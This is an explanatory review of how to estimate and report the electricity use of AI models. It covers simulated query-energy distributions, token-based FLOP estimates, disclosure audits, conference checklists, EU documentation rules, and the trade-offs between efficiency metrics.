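Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts underestimates the total whenever a few prompts use far more energy than the rest. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate the size of this error using a simulation rather than measurements. They calculated how long four designs based on large open-weight models would take on Nvidia H200 servers to process six kinds of request with randomly chosen lengths.

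The median request used 0.297 watt-hours, and the mean was 0.797. The most demanding 10% of requests used 57.8% of the energy, and the top 1% used 22.6%. Ordinary chat messages averaged 0.26 watt-hours, while requests that needed long reasoning on hard problems averaged 5.46.

Garland and Heneghan then simulated a year at an Australian university with 20,000 students. Users sent 17.2 million messages, which at 0.297 watt-hours each would take 5.1 MWh. The simulated total was 17.3 MWh, about 3.4 times as much. Three factors account for the difference:

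- The mean request uses 2.7 times as much energy as the median one.
- Each visible message leads to 1.13 requests on average, because software agents call the model again on their own.
- The actual mix of requests, including those extra calls, uses about 12% more energy per request than the reference mean.

In a 2030 scenario with far more use of agents, each message leads to 2.17 requests, many with long inputs, and the total is 15 times an estimate based on the median.

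The direction of this result is convincing. Llopis-Garcia cites a benchmark, AI Energy Score, in which models with reasoning used about 30 times as much energy on average as models without it. The factor of 3.4 is much less certain, because Garland and Heneghan had to assume how common each kind of request is. They checked the simulated speed of their servers against 13 published measurements not used for calibration, and 12 were within a factor of two. Their median is also close to the figures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But that agreement supports only the middle of the distribution, and the factor of 3.4 depends mainly on the demanding requests, for which no provider has published data. Garland and Heneghan's 90% range for the university's total is 3.1 to 47.1 MWh.

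Research often involves requests that use far more energy than the median. Solving 1,000 hard mathematics problems would take 0.24 kWh at Google's median per request, but 5.5 kWh at Garland and Heneghan's average for hard problems, about 23 times as much.

### Estimating from tokens

A token count reflects the length of the requests, so it is a better starting point than the number of prompts. The rule from the first section gives the computation:

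FLOPs = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose an experiment asks a closed model 10,000 questions and each takes 2,000 tokens, counting both input and output, for a total of 20 million. If we assume the model has 50 billion active parameters, the experiment needs 2 × 50 billion × 20 million = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed and its rated 700 watts, it would finish in about 34 minutes and use 0.4 kWh. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would use 4 kWh.

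No GPU reaches its peak speed in practice, and how close it comes depends on the work. A model can process many tokens of a prompt at once. Garland and Heneghan assume 40% of peak speed for arithmetic, in line with published measurements of 34% to 48%. The model generates its response one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to fetch the active parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Providers reduce the waste by processing many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them.

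The size of these groups can change the result more than any other unknown. In a 2025 study, Morrison and colleagues sent the same 2,400 prompts to a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100. The GPU used 0.018 kWh when all the prompts arrived at once and 0.358 kWh when they arrived at about one per second, a 20-fold difference. A customer of a closed service cannot know how many other requests the provider is handling at the same time.

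The 4 kWh figure also covers only the GPU. Applying the Olmo 3 factors for other computing equipment and the building raises it to about 8 kWh. If the model had 104 billion active parameters, like Kimi K3, all these figures would roughly double.

Two published methods give a rough check. Llopis-Garcia quotes default values that Bistline and colleagues proposed in August 2026 for large cloud companies: 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens, before applying a PUE of 1.10. His own method gives 0.039 kg of CO2-equivalent per million tokens for a medium-sized model on the world-average grid, or 0.78 kg for 20 million tokens. Even if all those emissions came from electricity, they would correspond to less than 2 kWh at the IEA's world-average carbon intensity. He adds that a less efficient set-up could raise the result 2.8 times, and that he has not tested the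 method against metered energy.

| Method | Energy for 20 million tokens |
|---|---|
| FLOP rule, GPU only, peak efficiency | 0.4 kWh |
| FLOP rule, GPU only, a tenth of peak | 4 kWh |
| FLOP rule, a tenth of peak, with other equipment and building | 8 kWh |
| Llopis-Garcia, medium-sized model | Under 2 kWh, or up to 5 with a less efficient set-up |
| Bistline and colleagues' defaults | 7 kWh if all input, 21 kWh if all output |

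Excluding the unrealistic case of peak efficiency, the estimates range from just under 2 to about 21 kWh. This range is narrow enough to show that the experiment used far less electricity than the 288 kWh training run in the earlier example, but too wide to show which of two similar closed models uses less. Reporting input and output tokens separately lets others repeat the calculation if the provider ever publishes its own figures.

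## Audits of disclosure and the rules meant to raise it

Outsiders can reuse a GPU-hour total, a token count or a meter reading only if someone publishes it. Three audits, covering conference papers, well-known models and the largest site for sharing models, each found that statements about energy or emissions are rare. Two large conference systems have rules on reporting computation, but neither requires an energy figure. The European Union requires some companies to report one to regulators, but not to the public.

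### Papers at NeurIPS 2025

McGinness and colleagues used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about every paper, including whether it reported the computational cost of its methods and whether its authors had considered the carbon footprint or any other environmental impact. The model's answer was yes to the first for roughly 2,100 papers (40%) and to the second for about 50 (1%). The few papers that discussed sustainability had no standard way of reporting computation, power or emissions.

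To choose the model, the team tested eight on 200 randomly selected papers. The five strongest gave the same answers more than 90% of the time, so the team used the smallest of the five, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to save energy. Its rate of yes answers showed no statistically significant difference from that of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This check shows that the models agreed with each other, but not that they were right, because the team describes no comparison with human readers. When one answer is rare, models can also agree on nearly every paper by chance. Two models that each said yes to a random 1% of papers would agree on 98% of them. A sample of 200 would contain only about two papers that mention environmental impact, far too few to show how many such papers the model misses. The statistical test also pooled all the questions, so errors in opposite directions on different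 questions could have cancelled out.

The percentages also depend on how the questions were worded. A paper could count as considering environmental impact without giving any figure, so the share that states emissions is probably below 1%. A paper that gave a method's energy use in joules but never mentioned the environment might have counted only under computational cost, so the 1% does not measure energy reporting. "Computational cost" is even vaguer, because a paper could earn a yes by reporting either the running time of one experiment or all of a project's GPU-hours. The 40% is also a share of all papers, including theoretical ones with nothing to report. If a tenth of the papers had no experiments, the share among the rest would be 44%.

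The use of closed models explains little of the failure to report energy use. About 40% of the papers used language models, and 24% used only open ones, so roughly 16% used at least one closed model, whose electricity use the researchers could not have measured. Most of the other papers could have included at least a rough estimate.

These weaknesses are unlikely to change the main result. Even if the model missed four of every five papers that mentioned environmental impact, the true share would be only 5%.

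### Well-known models

Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined what developers publish about their models. They took all 754 models from 2010 to early 2025 in Epoch AI's database of notable models and sorted them into three groups:

- Direct disclosure: the developer published a figure for energy or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- Indirect disclosure: the developer published the training computation or released the parameters, so outsiders could make an estimate.
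- No disclosure: the developer published neither.

Nobody disclosed energy or emissions directly before 2019, and indirect estimates were possible for only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell sharply. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models came with no disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues link the decline to the commercial models that followed ChatGPT, whose owners often did not reveal even the number of parameters.

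Some of the fall may reflect a change in who makes notable models. Companies produced nearly 90% of them by 2024, and a company with a paid service has more reason than a university to withhold information. The average could therefore have fallen even if no developer had become more secretive.

The categories are also broad. A rough estimate from rated power counts as direct disclosure, and released parameters count as indirect disclosure even if the training energy remains unknown, as with Kimi K3.

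Luccioni and colleagues examined which models people used through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models and publishes its traffic data. Of the 20 most used models in May 2025, one had direct disclosure (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) and three had indirect disclosure (two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral). Weighted by tokens, 2% of use was of models with direct disclosure, 14% of models with indirect disclosure and 84% of models with none.

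OpenRouter's traffic leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so the 84% does not describe AI use in general. It is also out of date, because within three months OpenAI's chief executive and Google had both given figures for the energy a typical prompt uses. If those counted as direct disclosure, the 84% would probably be lower.

When model owners publish no energy data, poor estimates can spread widely. Luccioni and colleagues read 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption that were online in April 2025. In 53 of them, journalists wrote that a query uses 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. The claim goes back to 2023, when Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who had no connection with OpenAI, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. A later estimate treated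 this cost ratio as an energy ratio and multiplied it by Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search. Only five of the articles called for transparency or caution. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, about a ninth of the 3 watt-hours reported.

### Models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face made disclosure easy in 2022 by adding a standard field for training emissions to its model pages. Four years later, *Hugging Carbon* found that only 2,422 of more than two million model repositories contain the field, and fewer than 200 give further details of energy or emissions in their descriptions. Together these make up about 0.13% of the total.

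That percentage exaggerates the problem, because many repositories hold copies, converted files or compressed versions of models that someone else trained, so their owners had no training emissions to report. Models with more than 5,000 downloads give a fairer picture. About 11% of them had enough detail on hardware, GPU-hours or FLOPs for the researchers to cross-check an emissions estimate, while about half had very little or none. These shares are approximate, because they come from a table whose entries add up to 6,638 models, although the text gives the total as 5,227. About 70% of language models fell into the group with little or no detail, compared with 10% of models for images or for several kinds of data.

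The published figures also contain errors, and some developers give different values in different places. The researchers compared their own estimates with developers' published totals for 292 models, first removing unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors. For the remaining models, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure, but 18% differed by more than a factor of three, and in those cases either number could be wrong.

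The researchers estimated 1,010 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Meta's Llama 3 70B, while Meta reported 1,900. Meta's figure may be higher partly because it assumes the hardware draws its full rated power.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS has required authors to complete a checklist since 2019. It now forms part of the submitted file, and NeurIPS rejects papers without it before review. The version that authors used in 2026 has 16 questions, each with the possible answers "Yes", "No" and "N/A" and space for a short justification. The eighth is about computing resources. The guidelines tell authors to give:

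- The type of processor, the memory and storage, and whether the machines belonged to an internal cluster or a cloud provider.
- The computation that each experimental run required, with an estimate of the total.
- Whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example in preliminary or failed runs.

The last point requires authors to disclose that extra computation took place, but not how much. The checklist does not mention electricity or emissions. Its question about broader impacts lists disinformation, fairness, privacy and security as examples, but not the environment. NeurIPS also does not ask where the computation took place, which readers would need to know to estimate emissions.

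Two papers from late 2026 show what authors can leave out and still answer "Yes". In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) trained language models to revise text without rewriting all of it. The appendix gives the hours each method took on one H100, and totals of about 260 GPU-hours on H100s and 34 on RTX 5080 cards for the main comparison. From the H100's rated 700 watts, a reader can calculate that the 260 hours used at most 182 kWh, counting only the GPUs. This is good reporting, especially from an independent researcher.

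The totals exclude evaluation, a later stage of training, and preliminary or unsuccessful experiments. Robinson reports that the later training took about 95 minutes on two cards, or just over 3 GPU-hours, but readers have no way to estimate the preliminary experiments, which Robinson describes in the justification as "acknowledged rather than included". If development took 82% of the GPU-hours, as it did for Olmo 3, the project would have used about 1,440 H100 hours instead of 260, though the true figure could be far smaller.

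*Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (Rincón, González and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods for predicting how atoms arrange themselves in a crystal. The paper also answers "Yes". Its justification names the GPUs, gives the number used per run (one to seven), and refers readers to training times for the team's own model. It ends with "we do not report the compute used during preliminary development."

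Both teams were honest, and neither withheld anything that NeurIPS clearly requires. Two papers are too few to show how common the practice is, but they show that a team can answer "Yes" without giving outsiders enough information to estimate the project's total computation.

### The checklists for language research

The main conferences on language processing share a paper-reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own Responsible NLP Research checklist. One question covers the number of parameters, the total computational budget and the hardware. ACL Rolling Review currently instructs authors to include all their experiments, "not just the final runs", and to give an estimate if they have no exact numbers. Under these instructions, Robinson and Rincón's team would each have had to give a figure for development.

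ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) announced the checklist and describes it as "intended to inform and educate". Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, and reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper for that reason alone. An author could therefore explain that the computation was small without giving a number.

Energy has become less prominent in these checklists. The *NLP Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), one of the current checklist's predecessors, let authors report total budget, average running time or an "estimated energy cost". The corresponding question in the current checklist gives only GPU-hours as an example. The checklist mentions environmental impact elsewhere, as one of several risks that authors might discuss.

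Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied what the older checklist had changed. They used anonymous answers for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding papers withdrawn or rejected without review. The table shows how many authors said they had included each item.

| Item | EMNLP 2020 | EMNLP 2021 | All four conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 70.0% | 70.2% | 68.4% |
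| Number of parameters | 60.0% | 58.5% | 58.2% |
| Average running time | 47.5% | 47.3% | 45.7% |
| Link to code | 47.0% | 46.7% | 45.9% |
| Number of hyperparameter trials | 37.6% | 39.9% | 39.2% |

Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist responses with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that Dodge and others had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of the ten items common to both sets more often after the checklist began. The comparison probably overstates the improvement, because the later figures are self-reported. At NeurIPS 2019, for example, 38.8% of authors said they had provided code, but the share fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. Applying the same reduction to their own data, Magnusson and colleagues estimate that the true rate for code may be about 33%.

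The first improvement, whatever its size, did not continue, as the EMNLP figures for infrastructure, running time and code barely changed between 2020 and 2021. One year is a short period, but authors who had been through the process apparently did not report more the next time.

Submissions with more "Yes" answers on the compulsory form generally had a higher acceptance rate, but those with "Yes" to every item fell below this trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything just to get through the form. If so, reviewers seem to have judged the papers rather than the answers on the form.

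Information was often missing where readers needed it most. Without the code, it is hard to work out how much computation a method requires. Yet among submissions that did not link to code, only 29.8% reported all three of infrastructure, running time and parameters, and 21.2% reported none of them. (These shares exclude submissions that marked any of the items as not applicable.)

Reviewers had mixed opinions of the forms. At two of the language conferences, 17% found the answers very useful, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 checklist, says only 34% of reviewers called the answers useful. The results are not directly comparable because NeurIPS reviewers could also reply that they had not read the answers.

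Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the completed forms so that authors would be accountable for them. The forms now appear as an appendix to every accepted paper, under a policy announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Any reader can therefore compare a "Yes" with the section it refers to, which was impossible for the forms of 2020 and 2021. Misleading answers can also lead to rejection without review.

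### The European Union's documentation duty

The EU's AI Act, unlike the conference checklists, has legal force. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the companies behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to keep technical documentation for each new model they release in the EU. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, this documentation must include the computation used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". The Act exempts most models under free and open-source licences, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

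A provider that does not know a model's energy consumption may base its figure on the computation used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). The Act's list of required documents specifies neither the GPU speed to assume nor the system boundary, so two providers could give figures that differ by a factor of four for the same training run. For example, suppose a model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk, on H100s drawing their rated 700 watts. If the GPUs ran at half their peak speed, they used about 3.9 million kWh. If they ran at 30% of peak speed and the provider also counts other equipment and the building, using Epoch AI's factor of 2.44, the figure is about 16 million kWh.

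The list is also vague about what "energy consumption of the model" means. The phrase seems to refer to training, since the list allows energy to be estimated from computation and the only computation it includes is that used for training. For a popular model, however, answering users may take more electricity than training did.

The public does not see these figures. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a voluntary code of practice for providers, describes who receives a provider's documentation and why. The EU's AI Office and national authorities use it to do their work under the Act, while companies that build products on a model use it to integrate the model and meet their own obligations. But these companies are entitled to a separate, shorter list of information, which does not include energy. A provider could therefore meet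 its legal duty and still belong in Luccioni and colleagues' no-disclosure group, and a researcher who pays to use the model would learn nothing new about its electricity use.

The Commission is working on a common method. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a consultation in April 2026, partly to support the design of a possible energy label for AI. The consultation ran until 15 May and included questions about what energy data companies can obtain for training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the AI Office planned to publish a summary of the combined answers. No binding method or label appears to have followed by early December 2026. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce the documentation duty in August 2026,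 so it can now demand energy figures even though it has not yet told providers how to calculate them. A label would matter more to researchers than the present duty because it would have to give the public information that can be compared between models.

### Whether rules raise disclosure

The best evidence that checklists help comes from the language conferences, where the share of papers reporting both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. These figures come from the papers rather than from authors' answers, and the rise began around the time of the first checklist. But every author at these conferences faced the checklist, so there is no comparison group. Scarce hardware and growing interest in large models might have led authors to describe their GPUs anyway.

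At EMNLP 2020, 70% of authors said they had described their computing infrastructure. Some of the gap between 70% and 15% comes from differing definitions, since "we used a single GPU" could count as a description, and the 15% includes papers from an earlier conference that had no checklist. Even so, the figures suggest that many early checklist answers greatly overstated what the papers contained.

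Authors seem to report mostly what the rules ask for. At NeurIPS 2025, far more of them reported some computational cost, which the checklist covers, than mentioned environmental impact, which it does not. This suggests that the checklist made the difference but does not prove it, because running times are also easier to find than energy figures, and readers need them to repeat an experiment. A voluntary option achieves little by itself, as Hugging Face's emissions field shows.

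The rules have probably increased the reporting of hardware and running time, along with a good deal of perfunctory compliance. They have done almost nothing to increase energy reporting, since no conference rule described here requires it.

How a conference asks about computation probably matters as much as whether authors must answer. If the form asks "Did you report your computation?", an author can truthfully answer "Yes" after reporting a fraction of it. Separate boxes for the GPU-hours of final runs and of development would make the omission visible. CVPR's 2026 form had such boxes, but they were optional. A third box could hold kilowatt-hours, with a note on whether the author measured or estimated them.

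McGinness and colleagues would require every submission to state its total carbon emissions. They compare this to the way people improve their diet by writing down what they eat, and they print their own total, 2.49 kg, on the first page. Requiring energy use in kilowatt-hours would be better, because emissions also depend on the local grid.

Organisers could estimate the share of false "Yes" answers to within about ten percentage points by checking only 100 papers, chosen at random from those whose authors gave that answer. They could also test the rule itself by showing an energy question to a random half of authors before submission and counting how many papers in each half contain an energy figure. With thousands of submissions a year, even a small effect would be detectable.

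## Comparisons of efficiency measures: what a paper should report

A conference that asks authors for an efficiency figure has to specify the measure, because a method can look efficient by one measure and wasteful by another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares models whose ranking changes depending on whether they are judged by parameters, FLOPs or speed. Authors also measure efficiency in GPU-hours, joules and money.

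### Six measures

| Measure | What it captures | What it depends on | How an author can flatter a method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Memory needed to hold the model | The model's design | Use the same parameters several times in one calculation |
| FLOPs | Amount of arithmetic | The design, the size of the input and the counting rule | Cut arithmetic in ways that do not save time |
| GPU-hours | Hardware occupied | The type of GPU and the software settings | Run the new method on newer GPUs |
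| Running time | How long people wait | The hardware, the number of GPUs and the code | Add GPUs, or optimise only the new method's code |
| Joules | Electricity | The hardware, the load and the system boundary | Count only the GPU, or test under an ideal load |
| Money | Everything the user pays for | Prices, discounts and the date | Quote a discounted rate |

Readers can judge from a model's parameter count whether it fits in memory, but can learn little about its other resource needs. Some models apply the same parameters in every layer, which lowers the count without reducing the arithmetic. Others, such as Kimi K3, use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they need far less compute to run than the count suggests.

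Researchers can calculate FLOPs without running a model, and the result is the same on every machine, but they count them in different ways. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) gives the example of an inner product, which multiplies two lists of n numbers pair by pair and adds up the results. This takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 operations. Researchers who treat a multiplication and an addition as one operation count only n, so two papers can differ by almost a factor of two on the same model. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that FLOPs also leave out the time spent fetching numbers from memory. Dehghani and colleagues describe a technique that splits large matrices into smaller ones. This can remove 75% of a network's FLOPs and still make it slower on a GPU, which handles one large multiplication better than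 several small ones.

Any cluster's log includes GPU-hours, but they depend heavily on the GPU and the software. For example, newer GPUs and better settings cut the total for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by more than half.

Two common measures of running time are latency, which is how long one request takes, and throughput, which is how much work a machine completes per second. A server that needs one second for a batch of 100 images has a throughput of 100 images per second, but every user waits a full second.

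Joules measure electricity use directly, subject to measurement error. The energy used per request also depends on how many requests a machine handles at once. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, Pronk and Zhao (2025) sent between 5 and 5,000 simultaneous requests to a computer with two RTX 3090 GPUs. GPU energy per request fell as the number of simultaneous requests rose to about 100, then levelled off.

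The unit of work can also change which model looks more efficient. Suppose one model uses 0.001 watt-hours per token and answers in 1,000 tokens, while another uses 0.002 and answers in 200. The first uses half as much energy per token, but it uses 1 watt-hour per answer and the second only 0.4. Pronk and Zhao prefer energy per request partly for this reason, and partly because models divide text into tokens differently. They found almost no difference between four models of about 3 billion parameters. An earlier study, which measured energy per token and used different software, had found a 47% difference between the most and least efficient models in the same size range. Nobody has established whether the unit or the software explains the disagreement.

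Counting only input tokens can be even more misleading. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, used a program to shorten prompts. When the program cut them to 30% of their length, the average answer from DeepSeek's chat model grew from 21 to 798 tokens, and the estimated energy rose by 2,140%. That percentage is rough because Johnson calculated the energy from token counts instead of metering it.

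A cloud price combines the costs of hardware and electricity in one figure that any reader understands, but it changes for reasons unrelated to the method. For example, the estimated price of the LISA project on Google's cloud varied more than threefold for the same number of GPU-hours.

### Rankings that change with the measure

In one experiment, Dehghani and colleagues compared a standard transformer with two variants on 64 Google chips. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, and the Switch Transformer sends each token through only some of its parameters. The Universal Transformer gave good quality for its number of parameters but needed many floating-point operations (FLOPs). The Switch Transformer gave poor quality for its number of parameters but very good quality for its FLOPs and speed.

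They also tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch like a token. They started from a small model, added layers to some versions and widened the layers of others, then trained them all to classify images. The table shows four of the eleven versions.

| Version | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 narrow layers | 51 million | 2.25 billion | 0.32 ms | 55.7% |
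| 32 narrow layers | 65 million | 2.98 billion | 0.43 ms | 58.8% |
| 48 narrow layers | 93 million | 4.43 billion | 0.64 ms | 61.8% |
| 12 wide layers | 102 million | 4.44 billion | 0.35 ms | 58.3% |

The wide version takes 19% less time per image than the version with 32 narrow layers, although it has more parameters and FLOPs and is slightly less accurate. It is faster because a chip can do many calculations within a layer at once but has to work through the layers one after another. An author who reported only parameters, FLOPs and accuracy would see no reason to use the wide version.

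The measures diverge even more when the patch size changes. A model with patches 64 pixels across has 10% more parameters than one with patches 8 pixels across, but it needs 84 times fewer FLOPs and 65 times less time per image because it divides the image into far fewer patches.

The same conflict appears among published image classifiers. The EfficientNet models were among the most accurate for their parameter count and FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were more accurate at a given speed on a V100 GPU. EfficientNet's design used an automated search that rewarded low FLOPs, so its strong results on that measure are unsurprising.

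Holding one measure equal does not guarantee a fair comparison. The Perceiver IO paper matched its new model's FLOPs by shrinking the older BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, while Perceiver IO had 425 million parameters and 40 layers. BERT may have performed worse because it was too small to learn the task well, and it would also have run much faster.

### How well FLOPs and time predict energy

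Dehghani and colleagues did not measure electricity, but more recent work suggests that FLOPs predict electricity use fairly well among similar models and poorly among different ones. *CARB* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between FLOPs and energy for convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, but changing the numerical precision altered the energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37 without changing the number of operations. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on image classifiers that found a significant correlation within each architecture but little between architectures.

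*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) tested models that analyse computer code. FLOPs correlated with energy when the models looked for security flaws, but not when they looked for duplicated code. Choosing a model by its FLOPs would have missed some that used little energy despite doing a lot of arithmetic.

Running time is a better guide to energy use than parameter count on a given machine. *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, an October 2026 comparison of ways to use language models for software work, found a correlation of 0.987 between energy and time, both on logarithmic scales and averaged over three machines. Between machines, the slower one can use less energy. For the simplest set-up, a workstation took 42% longer than a server with H100 GPUs but used half as much energy. Parameter count was a poor guide, since two models with 7 billion parameters each differed 6.4-fold in average energy. *Optimising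 for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) also rejects parameter count as a substitute for measuring energy.

Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available measure, which is more than most authors will do. A paper that compares methods should at least report energy and running time, measured on the same hardware, and name that hardware. It should also report FLOPs, and how they were counted, for readers who have other machines, and the number of parameters for readers who need to know whether the model fits in memory. Readers can work out GPU-hours from the running time and the number of GPUs. A monetary cost is useful only if the paper also gives the price used to calculate it and the date.

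### Accuracy-against-cost curves

A figure for energy or compute means little without the accuracy achieved. The simplest way to show both is a graph with energy or compute on one axis and accuracy on the other, and a point for each model or training budget. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Anyone who picks a model outside this set could have had a more accurate one that used no more energy or compute, or an equally accurate one that used less.

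Which models are on the front depends on whether the comparison uses FLOPs or time per image. Each measure puts nine of the eleven vision transformers on the front, but not the same nine. The wide version in the table is on the front only for time, and the smallest of the eleven only for FLOPs.

A single ratio, such as accuracy per joule, often ranks a useless model first, though some authors prefer it because it gives a clear winner. Suppose a large model scores 84.0% using 10 units of energy, a medium one 83.2% using 1, and a small one 80.1% using 0.2. Their ratios are 8.4, 83.2 and 400.5 points per unit. If the test consisted of yes-or-no questions, a program that guessed the answers would score 50%, and if it used 0.001 units, it would rank first with a ratio of 50,000.

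A ratio also rewards authors who stop training too early, as McGinness and colleagues point out. If a model reaches 35% accuracy after 1 kWh, 57% after 2 and 86% after 6, its accuracy per kWh falls from 35 points to 28.5 and then 14.3, so the model scores best if training stops after the first kilowatt-hour.

A graph lets readers choose a model that fits their needs, whereas a ratio ranks the models the same way for everyone. On a graph, a reader who needs 83% accuracy can see that the medium model is enough, and that the last 0.8 points require ten times as many units. A reader who can use only 0.5 units can see that the small model is the best available.

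### A constant for training efficiency

McGinness and colleagues propose a different single number, which describes how quickly a model learns. They fit this formula to its accuracy during training:

A = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here A is the model's accuracy once its total compute, energy use or emissions reach t, measured in FLOPs, joules or grams of CO2. A_max is the ceiling that the accuracy approaches, and t₀ allows for a delay at the start. The constant k sets the speed of learning, so that each time t increases by 1/k, the gap between A and A_max shrinks by 63%. A program fits A_max, t₀ and k by least squares, minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the formula and the data.

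The formula improves on an earlier proposal, k = −ln(1 − A)/t, which assumed that every model would eventually reach 100%. If the real ceiling is much lower, the earlier formula still favours models that stop early.

The team ran only small tests, training six well-known models on one desktop GPU, two on each of three simple datasets (pictures of clothing, sentences from film reviews and census records). On each dataset, training the model with the higher k emitted less CO2, but these are only three comparisons, and all three would agree by chance one time in eight. A power law usually fitted the data better, especially once accuracy had levelled off. The team still recommends k because a power law needs two numbers to describe the speed of learning, and a pair of numbers is harder to compare than a single one.

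Ranking methods by k alone can put the worse one first. For example, a quick method might have a ceiling of 70% and k = 1 per kWh, and a slow one a ceiling of 90% and k = 0.5 per kWh, with no delay in either. The slow method overtakes the quick one after about 2.5 kWh and, after about 3 kWh, reaches 70%, which the quick method never quite does. Researchers can also raise k by choosing settings that make a model learn fast and then stall. Dehghani and colleagues show an image classifier that learned faster with lower weight decay but ended up less accurate.

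McGinness and colleagues usefully report the ceiling as a separate number, and suggest that future versions use the best model's ceiling for every model. Publishing the whole learning curve would be simpler and let readers fit whatever formula they like. Papers should calculate k from energy in joules, because a k calculated from emissions would change with the electricity grid.

### The smallest adequate model

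Their other proposal is a rule for choosing between finished models, called the "Smallest Model that Achieves the Job". It starts from the most accurate model and accepts any other that satisfies:

best accuracy − model's accuracy ≤ √(best model's uncertainty² + model's uncertainty²)

The next step is to choose the accepted model that uses the least energy or compute, which may not be the one with the fewest parameters. The table shows the rule applied to the three models from the earlier example, with uncertainties added.

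| Model | Accuracy | Cost | Gap to the best | Largest gap allowed | Largest gap allowed if every uncertainty were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 84.0 ± 0.8 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Medium | 83.2 ± 0.7 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.06 | 4.24 |
| Small | 80.1 ± 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.20 | 4.24 |

The medium model ranks first, using a tenth of the large model's resources. This is sensible, since the 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. But if every uncertainty were 3 points, the small model would rank first, even though the only change would be a less precise test.

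A noisy test therefore favours models that use less compute, and an author who wanted to recommend the small model could make the test noisier by shortening it. If each question is marked either right or wrong, the standard error of a score near 84% is about 0.8 points with 2,100 questions and 3 points with 150.

A stricter rule would set the acceptable loss of accuracy in advance, say 2 points, and require the gap plus the combined uncertainty to be smaller than that. The medium model would pass because 0.8 + 1.06 = 1.86. With uncertainties of 3 points, neither of the more efficient models would pass, so recommending one would require a better test. Researchers could also base the acceptable loss on what the job requires. The original rule compares models only with the best one available, which may be much better than the job needs or not good enough.

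McGinness and colleagues took this approach when choosing a model to review the NeurIPS papers, but used a formal statistical test instead of the inequality. The test ruled out Google's small open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, so the sample of 200 papers was large enough to detect some differences.

### Public leaderboards

Several leaderboards already publish models' energy use or cost. Hugging Face's Sasha Luccioni leads one of them, AI Energy Score, according to Fortune (2025). The project tests every model on H100 GPUs, counts only the GPUs' energy use and awards one to five stars. These are some of its results for one class of text-generating models, including results from its latest tests, in December 2025.

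| Model | GPU energy per 1,000 queries | Stars | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 1.31 Wh | 5 | February 2025 |
| GPT-2 | 2.15 Wh | 5 | February 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.38 Wh | 3 | February 2025 |
| Apertus 8B | 21.74 Wh | 4 | December 2025 |
| Phi-4 | 28.74 Wh | 1 | February 2025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.39 Wh | 4 | December 2025 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 81.82 Wh | 1 | December 2025 |

The AI Energy Score table has no column for accuracy, so its ranking is informative only to readers who already know which models are good enough. Two of the top-rated models are GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and DistilGPT2, a compressed version of it, so both are of little use for most current work.

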